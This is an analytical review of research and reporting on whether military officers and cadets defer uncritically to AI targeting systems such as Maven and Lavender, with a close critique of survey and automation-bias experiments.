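This is one man's description of his own work, and we don't know from it what he did in those 45 seconds. He may have been the last of several people to review each target, with most of the checking already done. Forty-five seconds is also long enough to look at a photograph. His pace suggests that he seldom refused a target, but a careful reviewer would also seldom refuse one if earlier reviewers had removed the errors. The older process was also fast, at two minutes per target, and if that was enough time for proper judgment, it isn't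 obvious how much less would be too little.

Bloomberg reported that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithm managed 60 percent, or 30 percent on a cloudy or snowy day. A person who checked only what the software marked would therefore have missed tanks that she could have found herself. This is the error of omission from Skitka's experiment, and nobody reviewing a list of accepted targets would notice it. The percentages don't measure how many of Maven's recommendations were wrong, since a detector can miss most of the tanks in a picture and still be right about the few it marks.

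Bloomberg also quoted a US targeting official who was less ready to agree with Maven. He would not fully trust the system, even though doing so "would be faster", because it would introduce errors. He and the man who agreed quickly were from the same army and used the same software, so neither response can be taken as typical of servicemembers.

People who favour these systems reply to the argument from speed that software that sorts satellite images in seconds could leave an officer more time to think about the few that matter. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said that AI may enable better decisions by helping people to collect and analyse information faster and more broadly, and so reduce the risk to civilians. The technology allows this, but the result depends on what an army does with the time it saves. If the targeting expert who used Maven had kept to 30 targets an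 hour, he could have spent longer on the evidence for each one, but by his own account he approved up to 50 more an hour.

Workload and speed also depend on how many people are involved. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff were probably not reviewing targets, and a long chain of reviewers can be careless too, because each may assume that another has done the checking. Still, a unit with a hundredth of the staff has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

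### When an operator cannot see inside the system

To check a recommendation, an operator needs separate evidence about the same question, but does not need to know how the software reached its answer. An analyst can check whether the software was right to mark a shape as a launcher by looking at the shape. A pharmacist can likewise catch a wrong dose without knowing why the doctor prescribed it. Critics are therefore too quick to infer that operators cannot check what the newer systems recommend because those systems are opaque.

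Whether she has that evidence depends on what the software is used to identify. A rocket launcher is visible, but a man's membership in an armed group is usually inferred from patterns such as whom he telephones and where he travels, and there may be no single record that she can open to confirm or refute it. She can review the data that the software used, but if an innocent pattern led the software to the wrong result, it may mislead her too.

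Nadibaidze and colleagues describe such a case. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, analysed travel and telephone records to find couriers for terrorist organisations. It gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad, who travelled to the same regions as the couriers and spoke to the same sort of people for his reporting. Someone who looked up his profession would have found an innocent explanation without knowing how the algorithm worked. So even claims about membership are sometimes easy to check. But this check required information from outside the system, and somebody with the time and inclination to look for it. It is also easier to find out what a well-known journalist does than why an unknown man in Gaza or Yemen has changed his telephone.

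Opacity becomes a greater problem when one system takes its input from another. Israel's tracking software reportedly used target lists generated by other programs. An officer reviewing an alert could confirm that the man had come home and still have no evidence that he belonged on the list. If she assumed that somebody had already verified the name, and the person who passed it on assumed that somebody would verify it later, no one would have checked it, even though each acted reasonably on what they knew.

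### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known testimony that officers approved targets without judging them comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military reportedly used at least three systems. Gospel marked buildings, Lavender marked people, and Where's Daddy tracked whether people on a target list had entered their homes. Most public information about how officers used them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed military whistleblowers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise his reports alongside the army's statements.

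According to Abraham's report of April 2024, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and searched surveillance data for people who shared them. For the first two weeks of the war, intelligence personnel verified a sample of the names by hand and found the system 90 percent accurate. After that, his sources said, personnel treated the list as an order and stopped verifying. One source said that they treated the outputs "as if it were a human decision". An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, to make sure the person was male.

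Looking up a person's sex could lead the officer to reject a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The officer did not check whether a man was a militant, so this step could not catch a man marked by mistake. A better check was possible, since the army had previously confirmed that a proposed target was a senior operative, cross-checked his address and established when he was at home. That took much longer and would have meant fewer strikes.

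If the testimony is accurate, these approvals meet the criterion for uncritical deference on the question that mattered most. But if the list had the force of an order and the officers could not withhold approval, the deference was the army's rather than theirs.

However, the army had tested the system, which complicates the charge that it deferred uncritically. It took a sample, estimated an error rate and decided to accept it. At 90 percent accuracy, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people who did not belong there. A commander who knew this and proceeded had made a judgment, although one that many people would find appalling. But he could not tell from the sample which names were wrong, so the individual approvals were the last opportunity to find them.

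The Israeli military disputes this description. In a June 2024 statement, it said that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. The statement could accurately describe the rules even if Abraham's sources are right about what happened under pressure. The military did not say how long analysts took or how many names they rejected. It has an obvious interest in disputing the description, and the anonymous sources may have had their own reasons for speaking.

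Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that the initial accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were likely incorrect. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 report in the Washington Post. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement, the orders that determine when and whom soldiers may attack. They say this in a footnote to a paper on another subject and do not set out the evidence.

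The two explanations are also compatible. If commanders decide that a certain level of confidence is enough, an officer who receives a name above that level has little left to decide and may well spend 20 seconds on it. The disagreement is then about who is responsible. Abraham seems to hold the officers responsible for no longer checking, while Kahn and colleagues hold the commanders responsible for deciding how much checking was necessary.

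Christopher Elliott, whom Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, suggests a similar way to reconcile the accounts. He describes Lavender as a store of intelligence that officers could search, which is close to the army's version, but suggests that in practice they may have used it to validate targets. People in a hurry can easily start using software for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and asking the designers or reading the official rules would not reveal the change.

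Changes in the rules of engagement further weakened the officers' position. Before October 2023, the army reportedly reserved the category of "human target" for senior military leaders. Afterwards it extended the category to all suspected operatives and accepted more civilian deaths in an attack. An officer could no longer reject a junior fighter as too unimportant, however carefully she read his file. Nadibaidze and colleagues therefore attribute the destruction in Gaza to the combination of people, machines and military policy, rather than to the software's technical characteristics.

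The reports on Gospel have less detail about individual approvals and more about incentives. One source compared the work to a factory, with no time to examine a target in depth, and said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Reviewers used a checklist to assess the targets. Other personnel went over them again before each attack, but did not have to spend long on it. The army says that operational and legal advisers examined Gospel's suggestions further.

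By its own figures, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. A large enough staff could examine that many targets properly, so the number alone does not prove that review was superficial. But in October 2023 an Israeli colonel told the Jerusalem Post that, thanks to AI, the army could for the first time assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. If so, the supply of targets did not limit the air force, and the army could have spent longer on each one without running out. The hurry that the sources describe would then have come more from the way the army measured its analysts' work, or from political pressure to retaliate after the attacks of 7 October, than from a military need for more targets.

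If the accounts are true, this is the strongest operational evidence for the institutional claim. It is weaker evidence about servicemembers as such. The sources worked in one army, during the opening months of one war and under unusually permissive rules, and they chose to speak to a journalist. Some of them evidently understood that the checks were inadequate, so some officers were critical of the system even though they went along with it.

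### Maven in the war against Iran

The US military's use of Maven in the 2026 war against Iran is the most recent large case. Kahn and colleagues, relying on reporting by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, write that US Central Command used the system extensively. Information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, which helped US forces attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Küsters and Conradie say that in wars including those in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine, AI systems are already producing lethal outcomes without adequate governance.

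These accounts describe how fast information moved and how many targets US forces struck, but neither figure shows how commanders made their decisions. A commander who receives a file in ten minutes instead of two days could spend the afternoon reading it or approve it at once. The number of strikes makes immediate approval more worrying, but US forces might have examined many of the targets before the war, as armies commonly do with fixed sites such as air bases and missile depots. In that case, the software would have been retrieving earlier human decisions as well as proposing new ones.

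The evidence on Maven in Iran therefore neither shows uncritical deference nor rules it out. The evidence from Gaza at least includes people describing what they did with each name. For Iran, it would help to know how many of Maven's recommendations officers refused, at which stage and why, but Kahn and colleagues report none of this.

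## What officers, cadets and soldiers say about trusting AI

The testimony about Lavender and Maven comes from people who chose to speak to journalists. A researcher can use a survey to put the same questions to officers who have no account to give the press. Lushenko did this in October 2023 with senior officers studying at the US Army War College and the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. If they had trusted every system he described, the critics would have had good reason to worry about how these officers would treat an AI system's advice.

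### How a conjoint experiment works

If a researcher asks an officer whether she trusts military AI, her answer depends on which system she thinks of. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher instead describes a system feature by feature, and a computer picks the features at random. Each respondent rates several descriptions, and the researcher compares the ratings to estimate how much each feature affected them.

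Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an adversary of similar strength. Each description of the technology gave nine features. Four were where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), whether it was for striking targets or for something non-lethal such as collecting intelligence, how precise it was, and how far it acted without human control. Three were results: how many civilians died, how many soldiers the technology saved and how much it contributed to the mission. The last two were the rules that governed it (none, American or international) and another country that had adopted it, such as China, France or Saudi Arabia.

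One officer might read about a ground-based system that collects intelligence with maximum precision, shares control with a human, leads to two civilian deaths, saves 20 soldiers, contributes a great deal to the mission, operates under international rules and is in service in France. The next description might differ in all nine respects.

Each officer rated nine descriptions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 3 became .5. He then calculated marginal means, each of which is the average rating of all the descriptions that share a feature, whatever else they contain. For example, if four descriptions of fully autonomous systems received ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 4, their average would be 3.25, or .56 on the converted scale.

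The computer chose the other features at random, so the fully autonomous systems were, on average, about as precise and as deadly as the rest. If officers trusted them less, autonomy was the likely reason. The average marginal component effect is the change in the average rating when one feature switches from a baseline to another level.

In *Trust but verify*, an earlier article about the same survey, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses, which yielded more than 800 ratings. Nine ratings from one officer are less informative than one rating from each of nine officers, and his calculations allow for this. He calls the respondents a convenience sample, meaning he surveyed people he could reach, and says they do not represent the US military or even its Army and Navy.

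To check whether the officers were paying attention, he also showed them one description twice, before and after the other nine, and their answers matched 87 percent of the time. He treated anyone who took less than one minute or more than ten as possibly inattentive. The lower limit is lenient, since an officer who finished in a minute would have spent under seven seconds on each description. Still, the results held when he took attentiveness into account.

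### What the officers preferred

Multiplying a marginal mean by 4 and adding 1 converts it back to the original scale, so the average for full autonomy, .59, is about 3.4 out of 5. The table gives the main averages with their 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Feature of the system | Average trust (0 to 1) | 95% confidence interval | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | .70 | .67–.73 | 3.8 |
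| Substantial precision | .62 | .59–.65 | 3.5 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | .56–.63 | 3.4 |
| Control shared with a human | .68 | .65–.71 | 3.7 |
| Full autonomy | .59 | .56–.62 | 3.4 |
| Used to collect intelligence | .68 | .64–.72 | 3.7 |
| Used for protection | .66 | .62–.69 | 3.6 |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | .64–.70 | 3.7 |
| International oversight | .67 | .64–.70 | 3.7 |
| US oversight | .66 | .63–.69 | 3.6 |
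| Fewest soldiers saved | .58 | .54–.61 | 3.3 |
| Most civilians killed | .47 | .43–.50 | 2.9 |

Civilian deaths affected trust far more than anything else. Trust was .31 lower for the systems that killed the most civilians than for those that killed at most two, which puts trust in the less deadly systems at about .78, or 4.1 out of 5. Trust was .09 lower for full autonomy than for shared control, and .11 lower for moderate precision than for maximum precision.

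One officer said he distrusted any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save no more than two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. He could apply the same rule to artillery, so the survey's largest effect is good evidence that officers care about civilian deaths but much weaker evidence about how they judge AI in particular.

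The results on human control are more specific to AI. Officers trusted systems that shared control with a human more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones, so more human control did not always increase trust. They objected to autonomy most in systems used to kill people. Full autonomy in a strike system lowered trust by .12, whereas shared control in systems for intelligence, communications or protection raised it by about as much.

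Officers seem to have wanted some oversight, whether American or international. International rules raised trust by .09 compared with none, but average trust under international and US oversight, .67 and .66, was statistically indistinguishable. Lushenko still emphasises international oversight, and one officer wrote that it mattered because American oversight would only ensure compliance with American law.

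The predictions about the platform and about other countries' use of the technology found little support. Officers trusted ground, air and space systems about equally, and it made no clear difference which other country had adopted the technology. Nearly all of them identified China and Russia as adversaries, so the second result can't be explained by officers not knowing who the adversaries were. A few said Chinese use would worry them, one because China might also have developed countermeasures, but officers as a group showed no sign of trusting the technology more out of fear of falling behind.

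He also reports that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted it more, by .14. This finding is less certain than the others because he did not assign that opinion at random, so officers who hold it may differ in other ways, and because the result met only his loosest standard of statistical significance.

### Selective, and still fairly trusting

Lushenko takes these results as evidence against uncritical deference. The officers' ratings changed with a system's precision and the number of civilians it killed, in directions that most people would consider sensible. If the officers had trusted machines simply because they were machines, neither factor would have affected their ratings.

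A critic could argue that the trust ratings in the same table are high. Officers gave fully autonomous systems 3.4 out of 5, which is closer to trust than to distrust, and Lushenko remarks that trust was still high at lower levels of precision. Only the systems that killed the most civilians averaged below the midpoint, and the confidence interval for that average extends up to the midpoint. Lushenko nonetheless stresses in *Trust but verify* that servicemembers can be sceptical of working alongside AI.

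Neither side should read much into the average level of trust, because it depends on the mix of systems described. If Lushenko had left out the deadliest systems, the averages for full autonomy and moderate precision would have been higher, even if officers' views of both had stayed the same. An average also doesn't show how much officers disagree. If 59 percent strongly trusted a system and the other 41 percent strongly distrusted it, the mean would still be .59. The differences between the averages are therefore better evidence than the averages themselves, and they favour Lushenko's view that officers are selective.

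However, they were selective about which systems to trust, while uncritical deference means accepting a system's recommendations without checking them. An officer could reject nine systems out of ten, then approve everything the tenth one proposed without looking. One respondent wanted precision above 95 percent from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. Even a system that met this demanding standard could be wrong about 4 targets in every 100.

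The survey also did not test whether officers would notice that an apparently precise system had just made a mistake, which is much harder than preferring a system known to be precise. Each description told them how precise the system was and how many civilians had died. An officer who receives a real recommendation may know neither for certain.

Some of the written comments are blanket statements about AI. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," wrote one officer, who added that AI was still a big part of the future. Acting on that distrust would be algorithm aversion. Another insisted that AI should never have the final decision on whether to go ahead. A human could follow that rule by reviewing the AI's recommendations carefully, but also by approving every one.

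### Objections and Lushenko's replies

The most obvious objection to the survey is that nobody in it received any advice. Lushenko defends his definition of trust by saying that researchers can measure it and test it in experiments, and that it resembles one the US Department of Defense uses. He adds that these officers will test, field and manage military AI, and that a technology can disappoint if its users do not trust it. These are good reasons to study trust, but they do not make it a measure of behaviour.

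He also presents the sample as a hard test of his expectations, because older officers in a conservative institution may be inclined to distrust AI. But that possible distrust makes the survey weaker evidence against the claim that servicemembers defer uncritically. A survey of the group most likely to trust machines indiscriminately would be more convincing.

The article also draws conclusions about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but its scenario describes Army forces adopting a new technology during a war that has already begun. The scenario mentions neither leaders deliberating nor software that advises them. Some of the systems carry out strikes, which is very different from helping a president or a general think. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko had described the same survey as a study of trust in AI "on the battlefield", which fits the scenario better.

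He answers that ground forces are decisive to the outcome of a large war and that senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategic aims, so they may judge AI by similar standards at every level. He cites a study by Miron and colleagues that gives this argument some support, since it found that senior British officers considered largely the same factors for tactical, operational and strategic uses. But he also cites research showing that servicemembers distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which he takes as a sign that they think about what a technology is for. If they do distinguish between the two, their answers about one may not apply to the other.

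Random combinations also produce some strange systems, such as Lushenko's example of a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. He replies that these combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning, particularly with software whose workings nobody can inspect, and may even make the scenarios more realistic. This is not very convincing, because although planners are often unsure which outcome to expect, they would still want to know how a radio relay had killed 200 people. An officer who read such a description might well have ignored the system's purpose and responded only to the deaths, in which case the survey would overstate the importance of casualties and understate that of purpose.

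He concedes that the survey lacked the stress of a real crisis and captured attitudes at only one moment. He claims that conjoint experiments reduce the temptation to give the approved answer, since an officer weighing nine factors at once does not have to single out any one of them as her reason. The respondents were also anonymous. Still, he expects strong pressure to conform in the military, where leaders set the norms for adopting new technology. It is hard to say which way that would push the answers, because senior leaders praise AI and also insist on human judgment.

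### Approving systems they do not trust

Lushenko ran a second experiment at the same two colleges in the same month, and its results make it harder to infer behaviour from trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), he asked officers both whether they trusted a technology and whether they supported it. He assigned them to five groups. Four read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

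| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

Officers were least comfortable with "singleton warfare," in which a machine makes strategy without human supervision. Trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, and support was 18.3 percent lower. For "mosaic warfare," in which people supervise AI that helps with strategy, trust was 10.5 percent lower.

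Officers supported minotaur warfare, in which machines direct people in combat, significantly more than they trusted it. Support was about 6.5 percent higher than in the baseline group, and higher than for any of the other three arrangements. Lushenko calls this gap between support and trust a trust paradox. He suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which their leaders regard as the key to defeating a powerful adversary. He also suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a kind of war that goes against their own preferences.

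An officer could reasonably doubt that a system works well and still want her army to have it because she thinks the enemy will have one too. In the same survey, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to adopt it too tended to trust the technology more. Competition therefore seems to have mattered to some of them, although the conjoint experiment found no such effect.

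This result weakens the case against deference that Lushenko later built on trust. If officers support systems they do not trust, distrust does not reliably predict refusal. The conjoint experiment measured only trust, so we do not know how many officers who rated an autonomous system at 2 would still have approved its use.

This support isn't evidence of deference either, because an officer can support adopting a system without accepting its recommendations. She could vote to buy the software and then check everything it produced because she distrusted it, which critics of military AI would welcome. The worry is that the pressure that led her to support the purchase might also lead her to approve the software's targets, and Lushenko asked nothing that would distinguish the two cases. Still, it is striking that officers disliked full autonomy in one survey and gave minotaur warfare the most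 support in the other.

The experiment also bears on whether attitudes carry over between levels of war. Average trust was significantly lower than the baseline in both strategic groups, even the one with human oversight. If officers trust a system less in a strategic setting than in an unspecified one, the conjoint results probably overstate their trust in AI that advises on strategy. Officers could still rank the features in the same order at both levels.

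Officers with more education trusted AI less, according to the same article. Education was not randomly assigned, so this does not show that schooling makes people sceptical. But war college students are highly educated, which is another reason to expect them to be warier of AI than the people who will work with these systems every day.

### Cadets

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. *Trust but verify* reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission.

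He denies that misplaced optimism explains the difference, and the cadets may indeed have knowingly accepted false alarms in order to find more targets. A commander can reasonably accept a detector that sometimes marks a lorry as a launcher if it finds launchers that nobody else would find. But the more false alarms a system produces, the more its recommendations need checking, and somebody who tolerates the errors without checking for them will strike more lorries. The cadets' ratings don't show whether they would check.

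Lushenko and Sparrow also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which addressed a common assumption in earlier research that junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars. In their podcast conversation with Henschke, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. He added that cadets could be as much "digital immigrants" as natives, despite their familiarity with digital technology.

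If armies can train people to trust a kind of system, then the level of trust in any survey partly reflects the training given so far. Critics therefore cannot assume that young officers arrive ready to obey a computer. But an army that finds its officers too sceptical could train them to trust the software more without improving either the software or their ability to spot its mistakes.

Sparrow also cautions against treating the young as authorities on technology. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders, who worried needlessly. Or, having never known anything else, they may no longer notice problems their elders were right to worry about. The cadets' greater trust could therefore reflect either knowledge or habit, and finding out which would require testing their judgment of particular outputs.

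### Interviews in Estonia

Unlike ratings, interviews can record why an officer hesitated or whether she understood the question. *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu (Pekarev, 2024), draws on 18 interviews. Pekarev and colleagues from a research group at the Estonian Military Academy conducted them between July and September 2021 with 14 officers, two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants. The officers ranged from a second lieutenant to a lieutenant general. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered autonomous weapons, who should answer for an algorithm's decisions, and whether a ban on developing such weapons was feasible.

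The dissertation also includes six focus groups, but their 53 members were ordinary citizens, so the findings are evidence about the Estonian public and not about soldiers. The groups watched a video in which an armed unmanned vehicle engaged an enemy armoured vehicle, then discussed such machines. Views were broadly similar across the groups, although some Russian speakers were more inclined to oppose autonomous weapons outright.

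Ten of the 18 interviewees lacked a thorough understanding of robotics and AI. The other eight had some familiarity with unmanned ground vehicles, through operator training or service in units that used them. If senior and experienced people in a technologically advanced country know so little about these systems, the trust they report may reflect their general outlook more than any particular machine. The same could be true of respondents to larger surveys, where a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show how much the respondent knows.

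Pekarev's method is also relevant to Lushenko's complaint that qualitative research on servicemembers is often non-falsifiable. Pekarev began with categories from his review of 41 articles about autonomous weapons, then searched the transcripts for patterns that might modify or contradict them, so an interviewee could contradict his expectations. But a researcher who starts from a list of published worries may recognise those worries more easily than anything else, and one of Pekarev's research questions already assumed that people were uncertain about how algorithms reason.

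For the dispute about deference, the larger limitation is that the interviews dealt mainly with unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons rather than software that gives advice. To avoid planting ideas, the interviewers left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined, and they encouraged people to treat the two as synonyms. An officer who said he distrusted AI might have been thinking of a robot that fires by itself and had no objection to a program that ranks targets. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, at a time when most European officers had little wartime experience with such machines.

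## The aircraft identification experiments

Horowitz and Kahn designed an experiment to test how people respond to a machine's wrong recommendations when identifying aircraft in pictures. They ran it on the general public in 2022, and Kahn and colleagues repeated it with West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as young civilians did, which counts against the claim that servicemembers defer uncritically. The strength of this evidence depends on what the published percentages include and why the cadets did better.

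### How the task worked

Participants first learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and nothing hidden, and found out after each one whether they had been right. Then came ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. The first five rounds were easier because participants could still make out all three features, while in the last five, one feature was completely hidden.

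After each answer, the participant read how a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, had identified the aircraft. The message described the teammate either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. It also repeated her first answer, and she then gave a final one. For example, a participant who had called an aircraft friendly might read that a well-tested algorithm had identified it as an enemy, and then have to decide whether to change her answer.

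The adviser, the description and the correctness of the advice were each assigned at random, which produced eight kinds of message, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. In a ninth condition, the team could not reach the participant, so her first answer was final.

The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, and the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. Participants did not know this and probably had no way to find out, since the researchers mention feedback only in the practice rounds.

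The sample message in the cadet study's appendix contains the advice, the participant's first answer and the two options, but apparently doesn't show the aircraft again. If so, participants had to check the advice against their memory of the picture. They had also already answered once, so the experiment is a better test of whether people abandon their judgment when a machine contradicts it than of whether they would form a judgment at all if the advice came first.

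### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

The 2022 survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

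They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it, by analogy with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved. To test this, they built an index of AI background from questions about factual knowledge of AI, programming experience, use of products that contain AI, and how much people had heard or read about it.

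The results showed the curve. After AI advice, people with the least AI background had a 20 percent probability of changing their answer. The probability peaked at 25 percent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. When background was measured by familiarity alone, meaning exposure to the subject through news, friends or work, the probability rose from 19 percent at the lowest level to a higher peak of 29 percent in the middle, then fell to 22 percent at the highest level.

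However, the curve shows how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. Half of the advice was right, so some of the people at the peak were correcting their own mistakes. Someone who switches more often may be over-relying on the AI, or may be less sure of their first answer and more willing to accept a correction. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on relatively few people. The index ran from 0 to 1, and about three quarters of respondents scored below 0.32. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly.

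An analysis in the appendix is better evidence that knowledge improves judgment. Horowitz and Kahn scored each switch that affected accuracy as 100 if it corrected a wrong answer and 0 if it spoiled a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background averaged about 50, which means their switches spoiled answers about as often as they corrected them. The average rose to nearly 70 for those with the most background, whose switches were mostly corrections.

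People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who identified all five practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Any group that is better at recognising aircraft should therefore switch less, whatever its members think of AI.

### Cadets compared with young civilians

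For the second study, the director of West Point's compulsory introductory course in international relations invited 529 cadets to take part, and 236 completed the survey. They received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course grade for finishing, regardless of how well they answered. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

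Only the easier rounds counted towards automation bias. In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treated every trial as independent, even though most participants contributed several. The difference was still significant in a regression that accounted for this, though the evidence was weaker (p < 0.05).

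The cadets also changed their answers less often than the public did, and they were influenced more by how well tested the adviser was described as being than by whether it was human or AI. Their switching rate was .085 after advice from a well-tested adviser and .046 after advice from one still in testing. The rates for AI and human advisers were .065 and .061, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among the public, the adviser's testing made almost no difference (.117 against .114), and people switched slightly more often after AI advice than after human advice (.121 against .111). The paper's summary tables give average switching rates of .14 for cadets and .23 for the public, roughly twice these figures, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The comparisons between conditions are therefore safer to rely on than the rates themselves.

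Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the adviser's testing as justified confidence. A cadet who knows nothing else about an adviser has good reason to give more weight to one that has been extensively tested. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a claim about testing rather than recognising good advice. If an army told its analysts that their software had been extensively tested, but the tests didn't resemble the battlefield, the analysts who took the claim seriously would be more likely to be misled.

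The survey also asked about AI in general. The table gives net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |
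| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |

The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. They were much less likely to think it more accurate than humans, which fits their reluctance to follow it. Kahn and colleagues combined these answers and two others into a single trust score, and the cadets scored slightly higher than the public (.61 against .59), even though they followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often.

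This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of trust, including Lushenko's. The trust scores alone would have wrongly suggested that the cadets were at least as likely as the public to follow bad advice. A narrower question about accuracy would have predicted their behavior better.

### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the trials in the analysis, including those in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the regression gives adjusted estimates of 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Both rates are about twice the overall figures, and the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's.

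The trial counts also cast doubt on the study's other main result, about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as algorithm aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. They found aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and concluded that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice had not made them more willing to accept correct advice.

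But suppose a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly and the AI agrees with her, so she has no reason to switch. Unless the researchers removed her trial from the analysis, this scoring would count her as averse to the algorithm.

The paper describes a filter for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and that filter would have removed her. But the published totals suggest that the filter did not apply to all the trials in the analysis. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so without the filter, 236 cadets should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The published total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560, and the published total is 1,592.

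If the analysis had included only disagreements, the totals should have been about half as large, because advice that is right half the time at random will contradict about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants are. Those disagreements are mostly with wrong advice when participants are skilled, and split more evenly between right and wrong advice when they are not.

| | Cadets | Public |
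|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, expected | about 524 | 1,560 |
| Of these, disagreements, expected | about 262 | 780 |
| Trials in the published analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice, if half | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Scored as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Share of right advice scored as aversion | 89% | 90% |

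The shares of wrong advice that participants followed are close to the paper's adjusted estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent, which suggests that it is roughly accurate to assume half the advice was wrong.

The totals would also be the same if the researchers had counted only disagreements but included all ten rounds, contrary to their description. The AI would then have been wrong exactly when the participant's first answer was right. For the cadets, 20 errors at a rate of 8.3 percent imply about 241 trials with wrong advice, or 47 percent of the 516. That would make their first answers worse than guessing, which is hard to believe after they scored 77 percent in practice, even allowing for the harder rounds.

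More likely, many of the people scored as averse had agreed with the AI from the start. This would also explain why the two groups' rates were so similar. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the rate could not go much above 50 percent. Both groups came close to that limit because people seldom abandon an answer that somebody has just confirmed.

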